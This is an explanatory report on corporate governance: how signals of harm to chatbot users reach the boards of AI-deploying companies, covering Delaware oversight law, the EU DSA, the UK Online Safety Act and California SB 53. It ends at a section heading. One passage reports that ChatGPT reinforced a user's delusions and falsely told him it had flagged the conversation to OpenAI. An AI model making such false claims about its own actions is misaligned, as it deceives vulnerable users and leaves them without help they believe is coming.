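# What harm information should reach the directors of companies deploying AI

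## What directors do, and why news of harm may not reach them

Companies that offer chatbots and other AI products to the public learn of harm to their users in many ways, including complaints, software that flags conversations, lawsuits by families, and employees' warnings to managers. Little of this information is certain to reach the board of directors, which oversees the company and appoints its chief executive. Directors meet a few times a year and get most of what they know about the business from the executives they supervise. Companies must therefore decide what harm information should reach directors, how quickly, and by what route. This is a problem of corporate governance, the rules and habits by which people direct and control companies.

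### Boards, management and committees

"Management" here means the executives who run a company, such as the chief executive and the heads of product, finance and legal affairs. The board oversees them. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose *General Corporation Law* places a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board. At a large company, the board's role is to direct. Directors choose the chief executive, approve strategy and major transactions, and check results, but they do not answer customer complaints or test models.

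The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025) reports that the average board in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies, had 10.7 directors and met 7.1 times in the year. About a third of boards met five times or fewer. Alphabet's ten directors met six times and Meta's fifteen met twelve times. About 86% of directors were independent, which broadly means they had no job at the company or other close tie to it. On 65% of boards, the chief executive was the only director who was not independent, so the only director who saw the business every day was the person the board supervised.

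Boards divide their work among committees. A Delaware board can delegate most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. The New York Stock Exchange requires three committees: audit (which oversees the accounts), compensation (which sets executive pay) and nominating (which finds new directors). This report uses "risk committee" to mean whichever group of directors oversees risk. Few boards outside finance have a separate committee for this. Spencer Stuart found separate risk committees on 11% of S&P 500 boards, including 1% of those in information technology and none in communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports in *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned AI oversight to a specific committee, such as audit or governance. A warning about what a chatbot tells teenagers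 may therefore go to directors whom the board chose for their ability to read accounts.

Directors usually have no staff of their own to check what management tells them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, although a separate oversight duty requires them to try to have a reporting system. Few directors could check a technical claim unaided. Only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). In the survey behind Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), 53% of directors said they don't often receive real-time data between meetings.

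### Harm to a user and risk to the company

A deployer is a company that puts an AI system into use with customers or the public, whether or not it built the underlying model. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the "provider" of a system from its "deployer", but here a company that runs its own chatbot for the public also counts as a deployer. User-level harm is injury, loss or exploitation that an identifiable person suffers through an AI product. It differs from harm to the company, such as a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers, and either can be large when the other is close to nothing.

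In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. A more vulnerable person could have received the same message and acted on it. If Google's parent company, Alphabet, had then paid the family $10 million, the payment would have equalled roughly fifteen minutes of its sales, which were about $350 billion a year. No accountant would have singled out a payment that small, even though the family's loss would have been total.

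Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how far this gap extends to public filings. US listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers matched 1,901 AI incidents to the companies' filings from before and after each incident. In half the cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the matching is lenient, since a general warning about a type of harm counts as disclosure. Alphabet's filings counted as covering the Gemini incident on this basis. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for the omissions, that a single incident at a very large company may never matter to an investor. Filings are not board papers, but a board paper that ranks risks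 by their likely cost to the company would neglect the same kinds of harm.

So directors need information about users as well as about the company's exposure. The basic unit is the harm signal, any piece of information suggesting that user-level harm has happened or is becoming more likely. A complaint is one, and so is a rise in conversations about suicide or a memo from a worried engineer. A signal may turn out to be wrong. When a trained reviewer has examined it and judged the harm to be real and linked to the product, it becomes a confirmed case. Three severity levels keep minor and grave cases apart:

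| Severity level | Harm to the person | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distress or small loss | A chatbot insults a user, who is upset for an evening |
| 2 | Serious but not life-threatening harm | A user follows false financial advice and loses a year's savings |
| 3 | Death, grave injury or sexual exploitation of a minor | A user stops essential medicine on a chatbot's advice and nearly dies |

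The worked examples all use one invented company. It runs a chatbot with 10 million weekly users, and its nine directors meet once a quarter. A board of nine is ordinary, since 77% of S&P 500 boards have nine to twelve members.

### One report on its way up

A report of harm has to reach the company before anyone there can pass it on, and it may not. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, spent three weeks in a delusional spiral that the chatbot reinforced. Fortune (2025), citing an analysis by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, reported that when Brooks realised something was wrong, ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told him it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that the chatbot had no way to file such a report (*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*). Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and received a series of automated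 messages.

Suppose the example company does receive the report. A woman writes that the chatbot told her brother, who has epilepsy, that he could stop taking his tablets. He stopped, had a seizure and is in intensive care. Her report is a level 3 harm signal.

The support agent has a few minutes to classify the message from a menu of categories. "Wrong answer" and "unsafe reply" both fit, but "wrong answer" would send the message to the people who fix factual errors and no further. The agent picks "unsafe reply" and types "bad medical advice". The form has no box for what happened to the person, so the summary omits intensive care, which only the original letter mentions.

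**Safety team.** This quarter, 1,500 complaints carry the "unsafe reply" label. The team has time to read a random sample of 300, so the letter has a one-in-five chance of being read. If five of the 1,500 describe level 3 harm, the chance that the sample misses all five is about one in three (0.8⁵). A team can also miss harm because it is searching for something else. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times that OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Assume that the letter is in the sample. A reviewer reads it, obtains the conversation and records a confirmed case at level 3.

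The head of product wants a number that can be compared from quarter to quarter, so the team reports a rate. This quarter there were 1,500 complaints among 10 million weekly users, or 150 per million. Last quarter there were 1,440 among 9 million, or 160 per million. The chart shows an improvement, although the number of complaints rose. If level 3 complaints rose from two to five, the worst harm more than doubled. The rate doesn't show this because it counts an insult and a near-death equally.

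Small percentages have a similar effect. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and its published total of 800 million weekly users. Together, these figures give 560,000 people. The same share of the example company's users would be 7,000. The estimate covers signs of illness whatever the cause, so it doesn't measure how many people the product harmed. Still, a director who sees "7,000 people a week" will probably ask different questions from one who sees "0.07%".

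**Chief executive.** The chief executive reviews the whole business, and user safety takes up one line of the review. The line is green because complaints are below the company's target of 200 per million. It no longer mentions the brother, the tablets or the level 3 label. Such details are lost because of people's incentives as well as shortage of time. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that people at each level of management have incentives to report good news, which can leave senior management with a small fraction of the information that bears on risk. For example, a product head whose bonus depends on growth has little reason to add a footnote about this case to a green line.

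**Risk committee.** The evidence on this stage comes from finance. ASIC's *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019) covers seven large Australian banks, insurers and pension businesses. ASIC, the country's companies regulator, interviewed 60 directors and executives and collected more than 29,000 documents. The packs of papers for risk committee meetings averaged 293 pages, and at one company just over 700. One chair had recently seen directors receive 900 pages for a round of meetings and thought 130 would have been enough. One risk report mainly covered the green-rated risks first and those over the limit later. Another company broke down its financial risks by country and product but commonly gave other risks only as a total for the whole group. The report came out years before chatbots were a mass product, and regulators were pressing these companies' directors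 on risk. There is no obvious reason to expect shorter or franker papers at a young technology company.

**Full board.** The committee's chair then tells the other directors what the committee heard. ASIC found that these reports were sometimes informal and ad hoc. Investor Daily's *ASIC slams industry's non-financial risk management* quotes interviewees who described a "good news culture" in front of a full room, where "the better the audience, the better the news." At the example company, the nine directors hear that user safety is on target.

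The route is also slow. If the company closes its board papers three weeks before each meeting, a complaint that arrives the day after the deadline has to wait sixteen weeks for the meeting after that, while 10 million people a week keep using the chatbot.

Even if everyone along this route behaved honestly, the letter would still disappear. Some filtering is necessary because nine part-time directors cannot read 1,500 complaints a quarter, and a board that tried would be doing management's job with less information. ASIC accepts that directors do not need every piece of information, but holds them partly responsible for what they do receive. The usual remedy in other industries is to add people who do not answer for the product's results. Campos and colleagues recommend a chief risk officer who advises on risks without owning any of them, and an internal audit team that reports directly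 to the board's audit committee. At the example company, either could have reported the level 3 case to the board separately from the product head's chart, if someone had told them to look for it.

### What the board can do that nobody else can

Getting the letter to the directors is worthwhile only if they can do something with it that management cannot or will not do. They can question the chief executive and, if the answers are poor, appoint another. They can also set a risk limit, for example that after a given number of level 3 cases a feature goes offline and stays offline until the risk committee has reviewed it. A limit works only if breaking it has consequences. ASIC found management operating outside board-approved limits for months or years at a time while the board tacitly accepted it.

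Directors also control the chief executive's pay and can make part of it depend on safety. But a bonus that shrinks with each confirmed case gives executives a reason to confirm fewer, so the people who count cases should not share in the bonus. Executives can delay a product, but only the board can do so over the chief executive's objection. The board can also hire outside investigators who report only to the directors, so their findings avoid the route the letter took.

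Directors can do all this between quarterly meetings. The Delaware Code allows them to meet by telephone, or to act without a meeting if they all consent in writing. Ownership limits their power more than the meeting schedule does. In most Delaware companies, the holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director without giving a reason. A chief executive who holds that majority, as founders sometimes do, can remove a director for insisting on a delay.

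## What Delaware law requires directors to know

In the United States, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties, wherever its offices or users are. Whether the example company's directors could be liable for never seeing the letter about the man with epilepsy therefore depends first on where the company is incorporated. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Alphabet, Meta and Amazon are Delaware corporations, and OpenAI and Anthropic run their businesses through Delaware companies. Microsoft is a Washington corporation and Apple a California one, but judges in other states often look to Delaware's decisions. A company can also reincorporate in another state, such as Texas, where a statute presumes that directors act in good faith and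 shareholders must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law.

Directors owe their oversight duty to the company and its shareholders. The man's family could sue the company over his injury, but they could not enforce this duty against its directors. A shareholder could try to enforce it through a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit in the company's name. The shareholder would have to show what the company lost, and the company would receive any money recovered.

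### The duty and the two ways to breach it

The duty is usually named after *In re Caremark International* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million to settle charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. William Allen, then Delaware's chief corporate judge, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them information about whether the company obeys the law. *Does Caremark Apply To California Corporations?* (2019) quotes his view that a claim that directors had failed to do so was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

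The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to breach it. Directors can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, including by ignoring red flags that reach them. AmSouth, the bank in that case, had paid $50 million after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because they had a reasonable reporting system and no red flag had reached them.

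*Stone* also classed a breach of the oversight duty as disloyalty. Delaware lets a company's charter, its founding document, free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have such a clause. A shareholder who wants money from directors over a failure of oversight must therefore show bad faith.

### What a shareholder has to show

The judge Morgan Zurn (2026) restated in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that bad faith means an intentional dereliction of duty or a conscious disregard of it. Gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, isn't enough. The directors must have known that they were not doing their job. Few directors write that down, so these claims usually depend on what a court can infer about directors' state of mind from outside evidence, according to *Conceptualizing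 Caremark* (2025). Most of that evidence comes from agendas, minutes and board papers.

Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. A claim for harm to the company belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue without first asking the board must show "demand futility", meaning that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially. One way is to show that those directors, five of the nine at the example company, face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The shareholder must set out specific facts about each of them before getting the documents and testimony that a lawsuit normally provides.

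Most cases therefore end when the judge grants the defendants' motion to dismiss. The Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) counted how many survived such motions after *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 decision that encouraged shareholders to sue. About 44% survived in the first 14 months, and one of twelve did in the next two years. These are small samples, and the centre suggests that boards may have improved their procedures in the meantime.

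### Ice cream, a cancer drug, aircraft and harassment

*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. VanHofwegen's summary of the case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, describes ten reports of listeria that management received in the year before the outbreak. According to the shareholder who sued, none reached the board or appeared in its minutes. After the outbreak, the company ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment on poor terms, which caused the loss the shareholder sued over.

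Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety rules and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court found that insufficient at this stage. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring management to report problems. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell because the company sold only ice cream and could not survive without it. Directors have wide discretion in designing a reporting system, but they must try to have one at board level for a risk of that kind.

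*Clovis Oncology* (2019) involved the second type of breach. Clovis was a drug company that depended heavily on one experimental lung cancer treatment. Its board had a reporting system, but shareholders alleged that the directors did nothing after receiving reports showing that management was counting trial results in a way the trial's rules forbade. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, let the claim proceed.

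Zurn also heard the first Boeing case (2021), in which shareholders successfully pleaded both breaches. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Before the first crash, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety and did not require management to report on it. After that crash, the shareholders alleged, directors accepted management's assurances and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* calls Delaware's largest derivative settlement of an oversight claim. Boeing also had to create a safety committee of independent directors.

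*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to officers, the senior executives. Shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must watch for red flags in their own area and report them upward. It eventually dismissed the case, partly because the board had tried to deal with the problem, but the rule remains. At the example company, the rule would apply to the head of product, whose chart hid the intensive care case. *Algorithmic Oversight*, a short article by Matera, a professor of corporate law, argues that such officers are often closer to AI systems than directors are, so they must make sure credible warnings are passed up. Officers, like directors, are liable only for bad faith, so one who compressed a chart carelessly would probably not be liable.

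### The Boeing ruling of August 2026

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and had neither replaced them nor recorded the removal. Eight people had minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, but this time the board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders used the records of these meetings against the directors, filling 95 pages with updates the board had received and arguing that nearly every one was a red flag.

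On August 13, 2026, Zurn dismissed the case. A red flag must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious trauma, so clearly that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. Reports of an inexperienced workforce and late parts did not qualify, because these were business risks. The directors must also have seen the red flag. Board papers had mentioned formal notices from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the shareholders could not show that directors knew what the notices were about. Finally, the red flag must concern something similar to the harm that followed. Debris left inside aircraft was a safety problem, but it was unrelated to the missing bolts.

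The hardest item to dismiss was "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a manufacturing step correctly. Management told the board in 2022 and 2023 that false or mistaken stamps were a high-priority compliance risk. According to the 2023 report, the rate had been steady since 2021 and remedies had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn concluded that management was working on a continuing risk and had not called on the board to act. Directors can apparently watch a legal compliance problem persist for years without acting in bad faith, provided management keeps bringing them plans to fix it.

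Zurn refused to treat the reports as proof of disloyalty because the *Caremark* duty exists to make boards seek such information. If a long list of reported problems were enough to sue on, directors would face liability for doing what the duty requires.

The shareholders also argued that the board had kept production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn contrasted Boeing with Massey Energy, a coal company whose directors were accused of knowingly profiting from breaches of mine safety law, which no director may do. Boeing's targets did not break any law, and management had delayed them when problems arose. A court would probably also treat a chatbot company's decision to keep a launch date despite worrying test results as a business judgment, unless the launch would be illegal.

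### Are directors safer knowing less?

The two Boeing cases, both before the same judge, suggest that directors don't reduce their legal risk by avoiding reports of individual injuries. A cautious lawyer might advise them not to ask for such reports, because each one proves that they knew. But the board in the first case had heard little about safety and faced a claim strong enough to produce a $237.5 million settlement, while the board in the second had heard a great deal and won outright. The comparison isn't perfect, since the first case followed 346 deaths and the second eight minor injuries. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, mention that difference among the reasons the second case may have gone the other way.

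Other cases discourage deliberate ignorance too. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a 2025 ruling on a company whose directors allegedly had no board-level system for monitoring regulatory compliance. The claim survived a motion to dismiss, but it faced an easier test because the company had gone bankrupt and its successor, which brought the suit, did not have to show demand futility.

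Directors risk liability when they learn of wrongdoing and delay acting on it. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), the directors of Regions Bank learned of an illegal practice and took a year and a half to end it. The court inferred that they had delayed to plan how to replace the revenue, and it let the claim proceed. It also accepted that several warnings could together make a red flag even if none would alone. Yim and colleagues think the 2026 Boeing ruling is narrower.

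The lawyer's advice is therefore wrong about having no system but partly right about vague reports. Some of the FAA notices, for example, concerned Boeing's records of removed parts, and the workers who took out the four bolts made no such record. The shareholders would have had a much stronger argument if the board papers had stated what those notices were about. Zurn also set aside accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers, because the shareholders had not alleged that the board knew of them or had in bad faith failed to build a channel for them. A board with a respectable system and imprecise papers therefore faces little legal risk. Its risk is lower than that of a board that knows exactly which law the company is breaking and waits, but no lower than that of a board that knows and acts promptly.

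### Two trials and no verdict

Judges dismiss most oversight claims and defendants settle most of the rest, so directors had almost no trial decisions to learn from. Two recent trials seemed likely to produce one. The first concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Meta's shareholders alleged that Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders had ignored red flags about privacy and let the company violate a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order. They sought $8 billion from directors and officers, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a corporate law site at Columbia University. The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled on its second day.

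The court approved the $190 million settlement in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) notes that the settlement spared Zuckerberg from testifying. The sum is under 2.5% of the claim, and the court did not rule on whether anyone acted in bad faith. It is still a large sum for a harm to users that was mostly lost privacy. The existing government order probably helped the shareholders, because it gave them a specific legal obligation to point to.

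Blue Bell's trial began on February 24, 2026, eleven years after the outbreak. A committee of the company's board had investigated the shareholder's claims and decided to pursue them itself, then handed the case back to the shareholder's estate. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reported testimony from the company's vice president of operations that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, that Paul Kruse, then chief executive, stopped further testing, and that the products went on sale. Kruse said the company's leaders had regularly reviewed inspection reports, and described monthly board meetings and an "open door" for concerns.

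Testimony ended in late March. In closing arguments on July 28, the judge, Nathan Cook, asked whether "loose, unwritten expectations" that left reporting to management's discretion could satisfy the duty. The directors' lawyer replied that food safety information had in fact reached the board, and that even a complete failure of oversight would not be enough for liability unless the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026) reported the exchange and predicted a ruling later in the year, but none appears to have come by early December 2026.

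Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) judged that the directors were very likely to win, although their testimony had evidently troubled the court. If Cook accepts the lawyer's second argument, directors who sincerely believed that informal conversations were enough could escape liability, and *Marchand* would be much weaker at trial than it looked in 2019. If Cook rejects it, boards will have a strong reason to write down what management must report.

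### Is harm to chatbot users a legal risk?

Delaware courts distinguish the risk that a company breaks the law from the ordinary risks of its business. As Zurn explains, statutes and regulations set out what directors may not do, while a judge looking back can rarely say which business risk was worth taking. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), shareholders blamed the board of the software company SolarWinds for poor security after hackers attacked its customers through its product. The court dismissed the claim and observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk.

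Harm to chatbot users falls on both sides of this line. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam messages, the company's position resembles that of SolarWinds. Writing about the 2026 decision *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial*, LexBlog likewise reports that the duty concerns a company's own compliance, not the detection of other people's misconduct. When the chatbot itself tells a man to stop taking his tablets, the contaminated ice cream case is a closer comparison, because the company's own product did the damage. But food makers work under detailed safety law and Boeing needs a regulator's approval for its aircraft, while most of what a chatbot might say is subject to no equivalent. The man's family might still win a negligence or product liability suit. It is unsettled whether the risk of losing such suits counts as legal risk under Delaware law, since a company can lose one without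 anyone knowingly breaking a law.

New statutes are turning part of this harm from a business risk into a legal violation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars operators from running companion chatbots without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. New York has had a similar requirement since November 2025. Directors who learn that such a protocol is missing know that the company is breaking the law. If a user dies even though the protocol exists, the company may have complied, and the death may again be a business risk. Neither law covers advice about epilepsy tablets.

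The example company's case could turn out in several ways, depending on what its board had and knew:

| Situation at the example company | Closest case | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| No committee, agenda item or rule covers user safety | *Marchand* (2019) | The claim may survive if the court finds user safety mission critical and governed by law |
| The board receives a green line each quarter and never hears of the letter | *Stone* (2006) | Dismissal |
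| The board hears of the letter and of management's plan to prevent a repeat | Boeing (2026) | Dismissal, even if the plan works badly |
| The board learns that a legally required self-harm protocol is missing and waits a year to protect growth | *Brewer* (2025) | The claim probably survives |

The company's size matters too. A court could easily find that user safety is mission critical at a company that sells only a chatbot. That is harder to argue about Alphabet, which has many other products, and it is also harder to show that a single death caused Alphabet serious trauma.

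No Delaware court had ruled on directors' oversight of AI by mid-2026. The known derivative suits over AI, against Alphabet and Apple, concern training data and voiceprints, the vocal patterns that identify a speaker. In November 2026 the CLS Blue Sky Blog listed a report of a Delaware challenge to Meta's plan to raise capital for AI, a dispute about finance. None of these disputes would help a court decide how to treat an injured user.

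### How much the duty changes in practice

Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI changes the evidence but not the legal standard. Companies increasingly use AI to detect problems and filter complaints, so a model may determine which warnings directors see. Directors can't consciously ignore a warning that the model failed to raise, but they can ignore signs that the model has stopped working. Suppose the example company's software flags 40% fewer conversations about self-harm while complaints on the subject double. Matera would treat that mismatch as a possible red flag about the monitoring system, even if nobody has yet confirmed a case.

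This is a sensible extension of the cases, but no judge has applied it, and the 2026 Boeing ruling makes it look optimistic. A court might well treat a general report that detection software is performing poorly as a business risk that management was handling. The report would be stronger evidence if a statute required the detection.

In *Oversizing Caremark* (2025), Shiman studies every Delaware decision under the doctrine since 1996 and concludes that the supposed revolution in directors' duties is "more rhetoric than reality". Boards have changed their practices because they believe the duty has become stricter, yet courts rarely hold directors liable. This doesn't contradict Matera, who describes what a shareholder would need to prove rather than how often shareholders succeed. But Shiman's finding is based on court decisions, and some claims end in settlements. Besides the payments over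 Boeing and Meta, directors of the drug distributor Cencora settled a claim about opioid shipments for $111 million. The rare claim that survives dismissal can be expensive, although Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that at many companies insurers have funded the settlement.

At a minimum, directors must genuinely try to maintain a board-level system for reporting the central legal risks of the business, pay attention to its reports, and act when they clearly show that the company is breaking the law. Officers must report such warnings upward. The law does not specify how many deaths or injuries must occur before the board is told, or set a deadline for telling it. Nor does it require anyone independent to check management's reports.

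Lawyers who advise companies recommend more than Delaware law requires. Yim and colleagues advise management to tell the board about "yellow flags" as well as red ones, including complaints from whistleblowers and regulators. They also advise directors to consider whether management's response to a risk is adequate and whether the risk threatens human life, and to act faster if it does. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who represented Boeing's directors, stress clear routes for escalating problems (*Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*). Neither group says how many complaints make a yellow flag or how soon a director should hear of a death. A company that wants its board to see the epilepsy letter has to settle those details itself, unless another law does.

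## Statutes and codes that say what must be reported upward

Delaware law leaves the content of a board's reports to the company. Newer laws on online services and AI are more specific. Some require a company to give its directors information about harm. Others require it to report figures to a regulator that its directors could also use. Legislators wrote most of these laws with social media or catastrophic accidents in mind, so few would require that the letter about the man with epilepsy reach a board.

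### The EU's rule for the largest services

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, puts its heaviest duties on services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 41 of the text published by the Council of the EU, the company behind a designated service must set up a compliance team independent of its operations. The head of that team reports directly to the company's "management body" and may warn it about risks or breaches of the law. Nobody can remove the head without that body's approval.

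The management body must itself approve the company's risk policies and review them at least once a year, take an active part in decisions about risk, and devote enough time and resources to managing it. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, minors, public health, and physical and mental well-being. This list is broad enough to cover advice that is legal but dangerous. The company must assess these risks every year and before it launches a feature likely to affect them critically. An independent auditor checks compliance every year. The company sends the risk assessment and the audit report to regulators and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

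Article 41 does not require any particular figures. Compliance officers must ensure that risks are "properly reported on", so the company decides whether directors see individual cases, a rate or a coloured chart. A yearly paper that rated medical advice a moderate risk with good safeguards might well satisfy the rule without mentioning any hospitalisations. The article also sets no deadline for telling the management body about a death.

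The European Commission has classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act and given OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, August 31, 2026). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

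The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that these are only some of ChatGPT's EU users, and that it is unclear whether the designation covers ordinary conversation. They see a case for including it, because the risk assessment must cover a service's "related systems". But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. The question matters a great deal for harm to individual users, since a person can discuss suicide with a chatbot for weeks without triggering a web search.

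It is also unclear which directors would receive the reports. Article 41 refers to the management body of the "provider", and OpenAI's transparency reports under the DSA come from an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. If that company is the provider, reporting to its directors might satisfy Article 41. Those directors cannot dismiss the parent company's chief executive, and the parent's board might not receive the reports unless OpenAI chose to pass them on.

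The example company has 10 million weekly users worldwide, so it is almost certainly too small for any of this to apply.

### Ofcom's codes and the chatbots outside them

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closer to requiring that directors see actual trends. Ofcom, the communications regulator, issues codes of practice under the Act. A company that follows a code counts as complying with the related duties, but it may take other measures instead if it records how they meet the law. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* gives the maximum penalty for breaching the Act as 10% of global revenue.

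The first codes took effect in March 2025. SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act* reported that they already included a measure for each company to name a senior person accountable to its most senior governance body. Ofcom has since revised the codes, and its *Online safety regulatory documents* lists two replacements of the main code between September and November 2026. The measures below come from Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft published in June.

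Under Ofcom's *Summary of our decisions*, the most senior governance body of a large service (one with more than 7 million monthly UK users) should review each year how the service manages illegal harm and record the review, even if the service is low-risk. Large services with several kinds of risk should also have an internal team that checks whether safety measures work. That team reports to the governance body or an audit committee, so its findings don't depend on the people who run the product.

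Ofcom's most useful measure for a board concerns new and increasing harm. Large services, and smaller ones with several kinds of risk, should work out how often each kind of illegal content normally appears. They should then track unusual increases, using complaints, moderation records, police referrals and outside experts, and report them "regularly" to the most senior governance body. This is the only rule discussed here that requires a baseline. But Ofcom doesn't define "unusual" or "regularly". If a service that normally finds 20 cases of grooming a month finds 32, its managers decide whether and when to tell the directors.

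The measure covers only illegal content, and a chatbot that wrongly tells a man with epilepsy he can stop his tablets has probably not produced any. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) describes separate duties to protect children from some legal material, such as content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but these would not help him because he is an adult.

Many chatbots are outside the Act. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't apply to a chatbot if it only lets users interact with the chatbot itself, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. A companion app that only talks to its user would usually meet all three conditions. These limits mattered when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of women and children. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more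 powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reported that Ofcom admitted it lacked the power to deal with the scandal.

Parliament responded with the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026. It allows ministers to extend Online Safety Act duties to AI services to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI to commit listed serious offences. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) notes that this only lays the groundwork. In October 2026, Woodhouse still described the Online Safety Act's scope in terms of user-to-user and search services. Even if ministers use the new power in full, lawful bad advice would remain outside it because its wording concerns illegality.

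### California's quarterly report to directors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a timetable for informing directors. The law applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the rule about directors binds only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

These large developers must provide an anonymous channel for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share that disclosure with the accused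 person.

This reporting line is good because it gives directors both the warning and management's answer. But the definition of catastrophic risk is too narrow. It requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from its developer's control. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people in separate conversations over a year, an employee who noticed the pattern would probably have no right to use the channel, and the directors would have no right under SB 53 to hear about it.

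SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation of these reporting duties or the law's publication duties. The rule on informing directors is instead in the Labor Code, where the main remedy is a lawsuit by an employee for an injunction and legal costs. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting similar incidents to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

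### Reports that go only to authorities

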